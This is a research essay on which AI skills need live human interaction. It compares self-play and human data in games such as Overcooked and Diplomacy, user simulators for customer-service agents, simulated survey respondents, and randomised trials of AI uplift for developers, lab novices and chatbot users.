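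Advice to a distressed person meets neither condition. *RLVER* (2025) trains models for empathetic conversation using "verifiable emotion rewards" from a simulated user. A program can calculate these rewards consistently, but that doesn't make them a measure of how a real person feels. Bai and colleagues found that too much training on AI feedback made their model add stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of its replies to hostile prompts. A judging model may rate such phrases as kind while a person in distress finds them empty, and any harm from the advice may not appear until days later. A developer has to hear from the person who received the advice to learn whether it helped.

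## What can a system learn only by interacting with real people?

To learn many skills that involve people, a program needs only records or other programs to practise with. Emotional support is an exception.

*Recorded behaviour* is what people did before the system existed, such as old games or chat logs. *Fresh behaviour* is what people have to do now because no record covers it, such as answering a new survey question, but they can do it without interacting with the system. In *live interaction*, a person responds to what this particular system just did. Existing records don't contain these responses because the people in them were responding to someone else. Developers can copy recordings for free and share fresh behaviour between systems, but they have to repeat live interaction for each new version.

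### Why self-play works for Go but not for traffic

In a two-player zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss. Self-play can find a strategy with the best possible worst case, and in a balanced game that strategy doesn't lose on average to any opponent. This is why AlphaGo Zero could learn without human games, since people's mistakes could only help it.

A person's mistakes help a program that is playing against them in a zero-sum game, but hurt it when the two share a payoff. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) give a small example of each in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*. In the zero-sum game, the program picks a move that should earn 3 points against a good reply, and it earns 7 when the person replies badly. In the shared game, it picks a move that would earn both players 8 if the person did their part, but the person makes a mistake and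 both get 1.

A shared game can also have several good solutions. Suppose two cars meet on a narrow road, and each driver gets 1 point if both keep left or both keep right, and 0 otherwise. If the other driver keeps left with probability p, keeping left scores p on average and keeping right scores 1 − p, so left is better whenever p is above 0.5. Two copies of an untrained program start near 0.5. If chance puts them at 0.51, training pushes both towards always keeping left, and if they start at 0.49, they end up keeping right.

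Two drivers can both keep left or both keep right. Either outcome is stable, since neither driver gains by switching alone, and the rules don't determine which one people use in Britain. More self-play only reinforces whichever side the program chose, while a few seconds of British traffic footage would show which side people drive on.

Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018), in *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play*, proposed adding observed examples to self-play in this way. *Adversarially Guided Self-Play for Adopting Social Conventions* (2020) explains that the examples widen the range of starting points from which training reaches the existing convention. In the road example, suppose a fraction w of the program's encounters are with recorded British drivers. Keeping left is then better whenever

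p > (1 − 2w) / (2(1 − w)).

The tipping point is 0.5 with no recordings and falls to 0.375 if a fifth of the encounters are recorded. If half are recorded, the program learns to keep left from any starting point.

Programs invent stranger conventions than driving on the right. In Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players give each other hints, programs learned to use the hint "red" or "yellow" to mean that the newest card was playable. Cui, Hu and colleagues (2022) call such private codes "handshakes" in *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi*. A method called other-play, from *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2020), stops programs from basing codes on interchangeable things such as card colours. Programs trained this way played better with new partners, including people. But other-play wouldn't help a program choose which side of the road to drive on, because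 left and right are interchangeable too, and a program that can't rely on the difference can only guess.

Self-play fails in the ultimatum game for a different reason. One player proposes how to split $10, and the other either accepts or refuses, in which case both get nothing. A program trained only to maximize its own money accepts $1, because $1 is better than nothing, so after enough self-play the proposer offers $1 and keeps $9. But people often refuse low offers they find unfair. Suppose, as an invented example, that people accept an offer of $1 20% of the time, $3 70% of the time, $4 90% of the time and $5 always. Offering $1 then earns the proposer $1.80 on average, while offering $4 earns $5.40.

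Unlike in the driving case, where the program had an accurate model of what people wanted but not of how they went about it, here its model of what they want is wrong. More self-play can't correct this because the reward leaves out fairness. Records of past refusals would correct most of the error. They could still mislead if people respond differently to a low offer when it comes from a computer instead of a person, and finding that out would take live interaction.

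### Sharing a kitchen

Carroll and colleagues tested the argument with a simplified version of Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks share a kitchen. The cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook and serve it. Both earn the same points. The team recorded about 16 games between people in each of five kitchens and trained a model to imitate half of the recordings. They trained an agent with that model as its partner. For comparison, they trained other agents only with copies of themselves or with a group of other agents.

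Sixty people then played all five kitchens, each person paired with one type of agent. The agent trained with the human model scored higher than the other agents in three kitchens and about the same as the best of them in the other two. The other agents had rigid habits. In a ring-shaped kitchen, for example, they moved as if everyone would walk in one direction, and they kept colliding with the person until the person gave way.

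The imitation model of human players helped less with real people than it had in simulation. Carroll and colleagues suspect that people learned to work around the rival agents' habits. The model couldn't adapt in this way because it played the same way whatever its partner did, so an agent trained with such a model gets no practice with a partner who learns.

Carroll and colleagues acknowledged that their agent might have benefited from practising in a wider range of situations rather than from human data as such. Strouse, McKee and colleagues found good evidence for this in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (2021). They trained 32 agents separately by self-play and saved untrained, half-trained and fully trained versions of each. A new agent then practised with all 96 versions. Separate runs settle on different conventions, and the less trained versions are a reasonable stand-in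 for clumsy partners.

In a test with 114 people, who each played 20 one-minute games, this agent scored higher than both a self-play agent and one that had practised with a model of human play. People also preferred it to the agent that had practised with the human model, though that result was only just statistically significant. Without the less trained partners, the number of soups delivered with a simulated human fell from 10.6 to 4.7 per game.

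However, the rival that trained with a human model had very little human data to learn from. Strouse and colleagues recorded 25 games of about four minutes each and used half of the data, about 50 minutes of play across five kitchens, to train that model. They also used a model of human play to decide how many practice partners were enough, so their project wasn't entirely free of human data.

Even so, the method saves a lot of human time. Each agent trained for a billion game steps, which took three to eight days. At the speed of the games with people, that many steps would have taken over six years of continuous play with a human partner. The test with 114 people took about 59 hours of their time and cost roughly $1,200 in payments.

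*Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a case where varied practice partners aren't enough. A person who dislikes onions starts making tomato soup. An agent trained with Strouse and colleagues' method adds onions anyway, which makes the soup worthless. Its practice partners had made soup in many ways, but they had all trained for the same points and none had tastes of their own. As in the ultimatum game, the reward left out something people care about. The study recommends adding practice partners with a range of preferences, but someone still has to think of those preferences or observe them in people.

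### Diplomacy with and without human games

Diplomacy is a much harder test. Seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe and move at the same time. An attack often needs support from another player's unit, and the two players' orders have to match exactly. In the no-press version, players can't talk, so they have to guess each other's plans from their moves.

Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, trained an agent called DORA entirely by self-play. In a two-player version of the game, it beat top human players, winning 87% of the points over 26 games. In the seven-player game, where an equal share is 1/7, or 14.3%, one DORA averaged 11% against six copies of SearchBot, an agent that had learned from human games. One SearchBot averaged only 1.1% against six DORAs. DORA was strong when playing among copies of itself, but it had learned different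 conventions from SearchBot's. Two versions of DORA trained in the same way from different random starts were also incompatible, with one copy of either scoring between 3% and 8% against six of the other.

A year later, much of the same team built Diplodocus, which also learned by self-play but stayed close to human habits. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, first trained a model τ to imitate recorded human games. During self-play, each simulated player then chose a strategy π to maximise

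u(π) − λ × D(π ‖ τ),

where u is the expected score and D measures how far the strategy is from the human one. A large λ produces play like a person's, while a small λ lets the player pursue points more freely. Diplodocus assumed that other players had a range of λ values, then played with a low one itself.

The team entered its agents in a tournament of 200 games with 62 people. Each game had one agent and six people, who didn't know which player was the agent.

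| Agent | Training | Average score over 50 games |
|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | Self-play that stays close to human play | 27% |
| Diplodocus-Low | The same, but less close | 26% |
| BRBot | Learns to beat a model of human play | 23% |
| DORA | Self-play only | 13% |

The scores have standard errors of three or four points, so the table doesn't show that Diplodocus is better than BRBot. The gap between Diplodocus and DORA is much clearer. DORA's score of 13% with people is close to an equal share, but using the human recordings roughly doubled the score. None of the agents had practised with a live person.

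*Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, by Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, describes Cicero, an agent whose language model learned from recorded games, although negotiating in words seems even more likely to require live practice. Cicero plays the full game, in which players make deals by private message, and its language model learned from 12.9 million messages in 40,408 games. A planning program predicted what the other players would do, chose moves for Cicero and its partner, and gave that plan to the language model to turn into a message. In autumn 2022 Cicero played 40 games in an online league, with an average score of 25.8%, against 12.4% for its 82 human opponents.

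Cicero had learned to negotiate from recordings and self-play, and faced its opponents only in the test. Negotiation turns were limited to five minutes, and its planner considered only the current turn, not how a message might affect a relationship over the whole game. Nobody told its opponents during the games that they were playing a machine, so the result is poor evidence of how people negotiate with a partner they know is an AI.

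### Simulated customers

Developers now often train and test assistants with a *user simulator*, a language model that plays a human user. The benchmark τ-bench, for example, tests customer service agents that change flight bookings or handle returns. A simulator plays the customer by following written instructions, and software checks whether the agent left the company's database in the right state.

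In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) replaced the user simulator with 451 people, who followed the same instructions on 165 tasks. The agent, which ran on GPT-5.2, completed 63.6% of the tasks with people. It did better with most general-purpose simulators, completing up to 77.8%.

The simulated customers were easier for the agent to deal with than real people. They rarely complained when the agent made a mistake, and they tended to give names and order numbers at once, while people left things out. Of the people's messages, 29% were short and 15.3% were polite, compared with 1% and 49% for GPT-4o playing the customer.

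Zhou and colleagues scored the similarity on each such measure as

100 × 2 × min(M, H) / (M + H),

where M is the model's figure and H is the human one. GPT-4o's politeness gets 100 × 2 × 15.3 / (49 + 15.3), or about 48 out of 100. They combined many of these measures with task results and customer ratings into an index. The best simulator scored 76.0, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other.

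Stronger models weren't reliably better at playing customers, except within OpenAI's GPT series. In a small trial on 50 tasks, telling a simulator how people behave made some of its habits more human but lowered the index from 70.9 to 64.6. The simulators reported in most detail are from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may be better, but general progress in AI won't necessarily close the gap between simulators and real people.

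In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found that simulated customers can give an average success rate close to the one with real people and still be far off on individual tasks. They chose 18 shopping tasks on which an agent's success rate with simulated customers ranged evenly from 0% to 100%, with an average of 50%. With people in the United States, the average was 45.2%. But the agent's success rate with them was 30.8% on the tasks it had always failed in simulation, and only 39% on those it had completed 60% of the time. Part of the first difference may be luck, since five simulated runs per task are too few to show that a task is impossible. Luck is less likely to explain the second.

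The agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with white speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. Among people aged 55 and over, the gap was 19 percentage points, though only 22 people in that age group spoke African American Vernacular English. A developer who tested with one standard simulated customer would have missed the difference. Replacing Claude Sonnet 3.7 with Sonnet 4.5 as the simulated customer raised the same agent's success rate from 67% to 76%.

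Training on simulators can cause the same problem as self-play. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) trained a separate assistant with each of several simulators and had people compare the assistants. The choice of simulator affected how well an assistant did with people. Testing each assistant on simulators it hadn't trained with revealed a similar weakness, so a developer can catch some of these failures before testing with people.

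The human comparisons are also imperfect, because the people in these experiments were paid to play customers and weren't trying to recover their own money. *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026) tries to make the role-play less stiff by using software that offers participants optional suggestions as the conversation develops, instead of a rigid script.

Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulators to compare agents broadly, then having people repeat a smaller set of tasks. The human step needn't take long. Their own study involved 495 conversations, which would total about 80 hours at ten minutes each, roughly the pace Seshadri and colleagues planned for. A few hundred people could finish that in a day.

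### Simulated survey participants

Simulated people may also supply fresh behaviour, such as answers to a new survey. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, interviewed over 1,000 Americans and gave each transcript to a language model, which then answered questions as that person. The real participants answered the same questions twice, two weeks apart, to measure how consistently they repeated their answers. The model's accuracy is divided by that consistency, so if someone repeats 80% of their answers and the model matches 68%, its normalised accuracy is 68/80, or 85%.

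The simulated people reached about that level on the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) reports a score of 83% with the interviews alone and 86% with survey answers added. A model that knew only basic facts such as age and sex scored 74%, so most of the accuracy came from knowing how different kinds of people usually answer. The score fell to 66% on economic games, which are more like the ultimatum game than an opinion poll, so it would be unwise to rely on the survey score when using the simulations to predict how people bargain.

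A model can also be accurate without being able to tell people apart. Suppose 85 out of 100 people would buy a product. A model that predicts "yes" for everyone is right 85% of the time but identifies none of the 15 who would refuse. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) tested for this with digital twins, models that each use detailed data about one real person to imitate them. For each question, it measured how well differences between the twins correlated with differences between the people. The correlation was higher than the 0.145 for models given only demographic facts, but still only about as strong as the one between height and intelligence. The title of *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* (2026) describes the same pattern.

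Averages for large groups are easier to predict. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) trained a model on survey data and measured its error as the share of answers that would have to change for the predicted and real distributions to match. On questions left out of training, the error was 4.5%, compared with 5.6% when the national figure was used as the prediction. The gain is useful but modest, and the questions came from the same families of surveys as the training data. A developer could reasonably use simulated participants to choose between drafts of a questionnaire, but should still ask real people before relying on the answers.

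### Which skills need a live person

Using recordings, simulated partners or both, programs have learned several skills that seem to require live practice, such as sharing a kitchen in the video game Overcooked and negotiating in the board game Diplomacy. Testing whether the training had worked still required people, but the Overcooked test took only 59 hours, and the league games played by Cicero, the Diplomacy program, took 72. These are small throughput limits. A developer has to repeat such tests for new versions, but can spread them over more people.

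Customer service is a harder case. Agents can learn a company's rules and software from simulated customers, but these are too easy to please, and developers don't yet know how to make them behave like real people. Recorded conversations with real customers might fix much of this, in which case developers need better recordings more than live training.

The skills most likely to need live people are those in which the system changes the person over time. A recorded lesson shows how a pupil responded to one tutor's explanation, but a new tutor explains things differently and causes different misunderstandings, which the recording can't contain. Simulated pupils don't yet solve this problem. According to Seshadri and colleagues, earlier studies of simulated users in tasks such as maths tutoring mainly examined whether they talked like people, which doesn't show whether they learn like people.

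The same difficulty arises when persuasion continues over many conversations. A person may learn to recognise a system's tactics and stop trusting it, and Cicero's planner didn't account for such effects. In emotional support, a person may come to rely on the system or grow tired of it. Meta's chat characters are a warning, since the version its reward model rated highest made real users less engaged.

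This argument rests on how the tasks work, and experiments may prove it wrong for some of them. Carroll and colleagues had good reasons to think that an agent needed human data to cook with people, but two years later Strouse and colleagues trained one without it. A simulated pupil that forgets and misunderstands as real pupils do would be a similar advance for teaching. To build one, though, researchers would first have to observe how real pupils change over weeks of lessons with an AI tutor, and recruiting more pupils would not shorten that time.

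## Why are randomised trials with people slow, and what do they show?

To find out how an AI tutor affects pupils over several weeks, researchers would run a randomised trial. They would give the tutor to a randomly chosen group of pupils and compare them at the end with pupils who didn't get it. Such a trial can take more than a year from the first plan to the published result, and by then AI companies have usually released newer models.

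### What a trial adds to a benchmark

A trial measures what people achieve with a model's help, while a benchmark scores the model's own answers to a fixed set of questions. People may not know what to ask the model, may believe a wrong answer, or may spend more time checking its work than it saved them.

In a post about running a biology trial, METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI systems, notes that in early 2025 OpenAI's model o3 beat 94% of expert virologists at troubleshooting questions from their own field. That summer, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 novices a series of laboratory tasks for *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. About half could use AI models and the internet, and the rest could use only the internet. Access to AI did not significantly change how many people completed the main series of tasks. Two in five of those with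 AI never uploaded an image, although doing so might have helped them find out what was going wrong.

Researchers assign people at random because those who choose to use AI a lot differ from those who don't. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a study by MIT and OpenAI, found that people who talked to ChatGPT for longer each day were lonelier after four weeks, even allowing for how lonely they had been at the start. But participants chose how long to talk, so the chatbot may have made them lonelier, or a bad month may have led them to talk to it more. The comparison between typing and speaking to the chatbot is more trustworthy, because the researchers assigned each person to one or the other at random.

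### Where the months go

The biology trial's laboratory sessions lasted eight weeks, but the whole project took four people more than a year, according to METR. Before the trial began, the team had to design the tasks, test them and decide what would count as success. It also registered its plan in advance, which makes it harder to pick whichever result looks best afterwards.

An ethics committee, called an institutional review board in the United States, also has to approve the plan. It checks that participants know what they are agreeing to, can leave without penalty and won't run unreasonable risks. The committee also has to approve later changes, such as one on the second day of the biology trial, when the team relaxed the rule for moving on to later tasks because so few people had passed the first. Trials in sensitive fields may face a further review. For the biology trial, a separate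 board of security and virology experts considered whether publishing the results would be dangerous.

Recruiting participants also takes time. The biology trial needed people with almost no laboratory experience who were free for eight weeks. Specialists are harder to recruit. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who run trials of AI. One had recruited law students because practising lawyers cost too much.

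The biology sessions ran from 26 June to 22 August 2025, four hours a day on weekdays. Participants came in two shifts, morning and afternoon, so that everyone would have a workbench. Some trials also have a long wait between giving people a system and measuring its effect. In Dillon's experiment with Microsoft's Copilot, it was six months.

Hong and colleagues published their results in February 2026, six months after the last session. Analysis can go faster than that, but rushing it risks errors. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) cites evidence that about a quarter of articles contain significant coding errors, even in fields where authors have to share their data and code.

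Money shortens some of these stages but not the follow-up. If a trial needs N people, recruiters enrol r of them a day and each person takes part for F days, the last person finishes after

N / r + F days.

Suppose a trial enrols 800 people (N) at 10 a day (r) and follows each of them for 180 days (F). The last person finishes on day 260. With ten times as many recruiters, enrolment takes eight days instead of 80, and the last person finishes on day 188. Adding even more recruiters can't make the trial shorter than the 180 days of follow-up.

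The biology trial cost $1.9 million. METR compares this with two leading biology benchmarks, which cost about $0.4 million and $2.9 million, and argues that people who can run such trials well are harder to find than funding.

### How many people a trial needs

The number of people a trial needs depends on how large the effect is compared with ordinary differences between people. Researchers express this as d, the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individuals vary. In the chatbot study, loneliness scores ran from 1 to 4 and had a standard deviation of 0.77 at the start, so an effect of d = 0.2 would be a difference of about 0.15 points.

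With n people in each group, chance alone typically makes the two averages differ by about √(2/n) standard deviations. For an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the effect has to be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 times as large as that. So

d = 2.8 × √(2/n), which gives n = 2 × 2.8² / d² ≈ 16/d².

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends a stricter false-alarm risk of 0.5% for new claims about cause and effect, which raises the 16 to about 27.

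| Effect (d) | People per group, 5% risk | People per group, 0.5% risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 64 | 108 |
| 0.2 | 400 | 675 |
| 0.1 | 1,600 | 2,700 |

Most trials of AI are too small to detect small effects. Half of the trials discussed in Paskov and colleagues' interviews had 110 participants or fewer. A trial with two groups of 55 would usually detect an effect of about 0.54 standard deviations, but would miss an effect of 0.2 about four times in five.

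A trial that counts successes and failures needs more people to detect an effect if almost everyone fails. Hong and colleagues planned for about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to complete the main tasks, but far fewer people in both groups did. By the formula given earlier for robot trials, it takes about 70 people per group to tell 19% from 40%, but about 430 to tell 5% from 10%, although the success rate roughly doubles in both cases. The lack of a significant difference is therefore weak evidence that AI didn't help, and the team's combined analysis of all the tasks suggested a modest benefit.

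Researchers can run a trial with fewer people if they measure each participant before it as well as after. If the two scores have a correlation of 0.9, adjusting for the first one cuts the number of people needed to 1 − 0.9² = 19% of the original number, for example from 400 per group to 76. This works well for something as stable as loneliness, but it doesn't help with a laboratory skill that nobody in the trial has yet.

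*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) argues instead that such studies shouldn't aim for statistical power. After trying out a protocol on volunteers, the team concluded that researchers should describe in detail how AI changes the way people work, rather than test for a yes-or-no answer. A designer who wants to know where people get stuck would probably learn more from such a description. But researchers need a reasonably large comparison group to tell how well the same people would have done without AI.

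### What developers believed and what the clock showed

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports METR's first trial of software developers, which ran between February and June 2025. Sixteen developers listed 246 tasks, averaging two hours each, from open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. For nearly every task, a simulated coin flip decided whether the developer could use AI. Because each developer did some tasks with AI and some without, differences in skill between developers mattered less, and the trial needed far fewer people than the table above suggests.

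The developers mostly used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. The team measured the change in time as

S = (average time with AI / average time without AI) − 1.

Tasks took 19% longer with AI, although the developers had expected it to cut their time by 24% and still believed afterwards that it had cut it by 20%. Outside experts also expected savings, with economists predicting 39% and machine learning researchers 38%.

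The size of the slowdown is uncertain, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. It was measured in developers who knew their projects very well, and those projects averaged over a million lines of code. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five. Earlier experiments found time savings of 21% and 56%, but on artificial tasks. In one, developers wrote a very basic web server, and a model's training data probably contains many of those.

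### When nobody wants to work without AI

METR started a second trial in August 2025, in which ten of the original developers and 47 new ones worked on more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reports that, with AI, the original developers now took 18% less time (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and the new developers took 4% less (interval from 15% less to 9% more). METR considers these figures unreliable and thinks the true savings were probably larger.

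The trial ran into trouble because many developers didn't want to work without AI. Some refused to take part because they would have had to do half of their tasks without it. One compared working the old way to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI.

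An invented example shows how this distorts the result. A developer has ten tasks that would each take two hours without AI. AI halves the time for five of them and makes no difference to the others, so the true saving is five hours out of 20, or 25%. If the developer keeps four of those five tasks out of the trial, the trial covers six tasks and AI saves one hour out of 12, or about 8%.

METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made developers pickier. The way people now use AI caused other problems. Some developers worked on something else while an AI agent ran, so they couldn't say how long each task had taken. One developer completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI.

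Researchers can also lose a comparison group when its members secretly use AI. Although Hong and colleagues blocked AI services on the participants' devices and on the network, four of the 76 people in the internet group admitted to occasional use. That was too few to affect the results, but such a ban would be much harder to enforce in an office for six months.

METR has since tried a design in which everyone uses AI. Its *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned participants to work with Anthropic's Fable 5 or its older Opus 4.6. Everyone had eight hours to make the same model-training script run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as people with Opus 4.6 got in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

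This is easier to recruit for and takes each person about a day, but it only measures how much better one model is than another. To estimate the total effect of AI, researchers would have to multiply the results of several such comparisons. If a third model were 1.5 times as fast as Fable 5, it would be 1.5 × 1.8 = 2.7 times as fast as Opus 4.6. The first comparison, between no AI and some AI, would still need people willing to work without it. The pilot also used only one task, and the ratio could easily differ for another.

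### Four weeks with a chatbot

Loneliness and dependence take more than a day to appear. For the chatbot study, Fang and colleagues asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups. A third typed, a third spoke to a neutral voice and a third spoke to a more expressive one. Within each third, people discussed topics of their choice, a set personal topic or a set impersonal one.

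After adjusting for time spent with the chatbot, people who spoke to it were slightly less lonely at the end than those who typed, by 0.03 or 0.04 points on the 1-to-4 scale. They also depended on it less. These advantages shrank or disappeared among people who used it for longer each day. Assigning people a personal topic made them slightly lonelier but less dependent on the chatbot than letting them choose what to talk about.

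Loneliness also fell slightly across all the groups, but every group had a chatbot, so the fall might have been due to something else, such as holidays or the season. People used the chatbot for an average of only 5.3 minutes a day, and the heaviest user averaged 28 minutes, so we can learn little from the study about people who talk to a chatbot for hours. Four weeks is also too short to detect a dependence that takes six months to develop.

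### Timing people on long tasks

Some tests of AI need data from people even though no one uses the AI in them. A *human baseline* is a record of how well or how fast people do the tasks in a test. METR uses baselines to calculate a model's *time horizon*, which is how long people take on tasks that the model completes half the time. Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of four hours and 50 minutes, according to AXRP's podcast interview *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026).

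A person needs at least four hours and 50 minutes to supply one baseline for a task of that length. If three people each attempted 50 tasks that take a 40-hour week, the baselines would require 6,000 hours of skilled work. At the $150 an hour that METR paid in its first developer trial, this would cost $900,000. The limit is mainly throughput, since 150 people could do all the work in a week. As tasks get longer, duration becomes the limit, because timing a person on a three-month project takes at least three months.

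Before METR updated its plot in November 2026, the time horizon had recently been doubling about every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). At that rate, the tasks needed to test the best models become eight times as long every year. In METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn that these abilities are getting harder to measure. METR has added tasks far longer than the original ones, but the times people would need for them are estimates.

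Estimates of how long tasks take people affect the measured time horizons. METR's original analysis defined a task's length as the average time of the people who succeeded at it. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, points out that this ignores failed attempts, treats an average of very few attempts as exact, and relies on rough estimates where nobody succeeded. Accounting for failed attempts raised the time horizons by 28% to 47%. A consistent error as large as the usual difference between two people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time, however, changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The trend therefore seems fairly reliable, but a claim that a model can do a week's work is much less so. ErnestScribbler also notes that stronger people may have done the harder tasks, which could bias the trend,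 and that outsiders can't check this without more data from METR.

Long tasks can also need people to judge the results. METR asked models to design new tests of AI and had its staff score the designs. According to Newsroom America, the staff considered none of them useful.

### Are trials out of date on arrival?

Every one of these trials came out after newer models had appeared.

| Trial | Data collected | Published | Released after the trial began |
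|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot use | 28 days, on GPT-4o | March 2025 | GPT-4.5 |
| Developers, first trial | February to June 2025 | July 2025 | Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 |
| Novices in a laboratory | June to August 2025 | February 2026 | GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5 |
| Developers, second trial | From August 2025 | February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.5 |

The first developer trial was published only about a month after data collection ended, but the models it tested were no longer current. Even METR's one-day task had this problem. METR published the results for Fable 5 on 30 November 2026, when Fable 5.2 was already out.

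Models can also change while a trial is running. The biology team gave its AI group GPT-5 on day 28 and Claude Opus 4.1 on day 35, so the result is an average over a changing set of models. A new model came out halfway through the data collection for *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), though only 11% of participants used it. Researchers can keep the same version throughout if the developer agrees to leave it available, but then the results describe an even older model. Repeating the trial on a newer model requires new participants, so a trial isn't "a static benchmark that you can just re-run", as one researcher told Paskov and colleagues.

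Most trials arrive too late to measure what current AI does for people, so the 19% slowdown is not a sound basis for judging the models of late 2026. But the trials also exposed errors in quicker methods, such as asking people for estimates or forecasts. In the first developer trial, developers thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down, and their estimates were off by 39 percentage points. In the biology trial, both subject experts and skilled forecasters overestimated how many people would finish and how much AI would help. These mistakes come from how people judge AI, so a new model doesn't automatically correct them, although they may well be smaller now that people have more experience.

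Surveys are much faster than trials, and companies often use them. METR (2026) also ran one in May 2026, asking people separately how much faster AI made them and how much more valuable it made their work. If researchers survey the participants of a trial, they learn how far self-reports are off and can allow for that when they survey people about the next model.

Results from comparison groups stay useful for longer than results for AI. The biology trial provided data on how much a novice could do with only the internet, which experts had disagreed about. Those data will also become outdated as people learn new ways of working and search engines build in more AI, but probably more slowly than the models do.

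Other quick methods also have weaknesses. METR spent time inside Anthropic to judge how far AI was speeding up the company's research, and Newsroom America reports an estimate of about a factor of two. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't check the conclusion. At Epoch AI, Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) tested six models on the organisation's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of employees, including the two that lead its index of benchmark results. This is a quick and current check on benchmarks, but it measures models working alone, not what employees achieve with them.

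The delay doesn't seem to have slowed the companies. METR counted four new frontier models while the biology trial was running. A slow trial holds up AI development only if a company or a government decides to wait for the result. Otherwise, people use the model for months before anyone knows how it affects them.

### Running trials faster

AI could do much of the design, paperwork and analysis. In *UnexpectedParrots* (2026), experienced researchers used simulated participants to improve their study designs. Such simulations could reveal a confusing question before any real person answers it. Even if all of this work took no time, the biology trial would still take eight weeks and the Copilot experiment six months.

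A rolling trial partly avoids this delay by starting new groups before earlier ones finish. METR proposes running large trials about twice a year, or recruiting new participants continuously as models come out. If a new group began an eight-week trial every month, results would eventually arrive monthly, though each would still come at least eight weeks after its group started. METR suggests that AI companies could pool money to pay for such trials. Most of the costs are fixed, so adding another model is cheap.

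Several models could also share one comparison group. To detect an effect of d = 0.5, four separate trials would need eight groups of 64, or 512 people, while one trial of all four models would need five groups, or 320 people. The groups have to take part at the same time, however, because people tested a year later may be better at using AI. Several of the researchers interviewed also want shared collections of tasks, so that new teams don't have to spend months devising their own.

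Companies often release a product to some customers before others, which could provide another kind of trial with little extra work. If chance decides the order, researchers can compare customers who have the product with those still waiting. The timing can be informative even when firms choose for themselves when to adopt. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) used existing records of 300 million pieces of work to compare 718 firms that had adopted AI coding tools at different times. The tools made programmers more productive, but the firms' output rose by less. With AI agents, this was because people needed longer to review the code. Such a study needs no recruitment, and nobody has to give up AI. Its weakness is that firms that adopt AI early may be changing in other ways too.

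Early outcome measures can shorten the follow-up. Hong and colleagues recorded how far people got through each task as well as whether they finished, and the AI group was ahead at nearly every step. If progress in the second week reliably predicted who would finish, a later trial could stop after two weeks. But in this trial, the lead at the intermediate steps didn't turn into a clear lead in completed tasks. Finding out which early measures predict the later outcome requires running the full trial at least once, and it may need repeating when a new model changes how people work.

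## What becomes visible only once a system is in use?

Companies rarely wait for a controlled trial before releasing a model, so people often discover its faults while using it. Common faults can show up within hours, but rare faults and gradual harms take longer.

### What users leave behind

The simplest signal is a rating, such as a thumbs-up or thumbs-down in ChatGPT. Ratings cost the company almost nothing, unlike paid labelling, but they cover only the answers users choose to rate, and a thumbs-down doesn't show what went wrong.

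People also judge a system without meaning to. A programmer who keeps the code a model wrote has in effect approved it, while one who deletes it or complains about it has not. An abandoned task is harder to interpret, because the user may have given up or may have found what they needed early in the response.

In an A/B test, a company gives a new version to a randomly chosen group of users and compares them with users who still have the old one. This is a randomised trial, but the company doesn't have to recruit participants. Meta's week-long A/B test of its chat characters showed engagement falling. An A/B test measures only what the company records, such as ratings or time spent.

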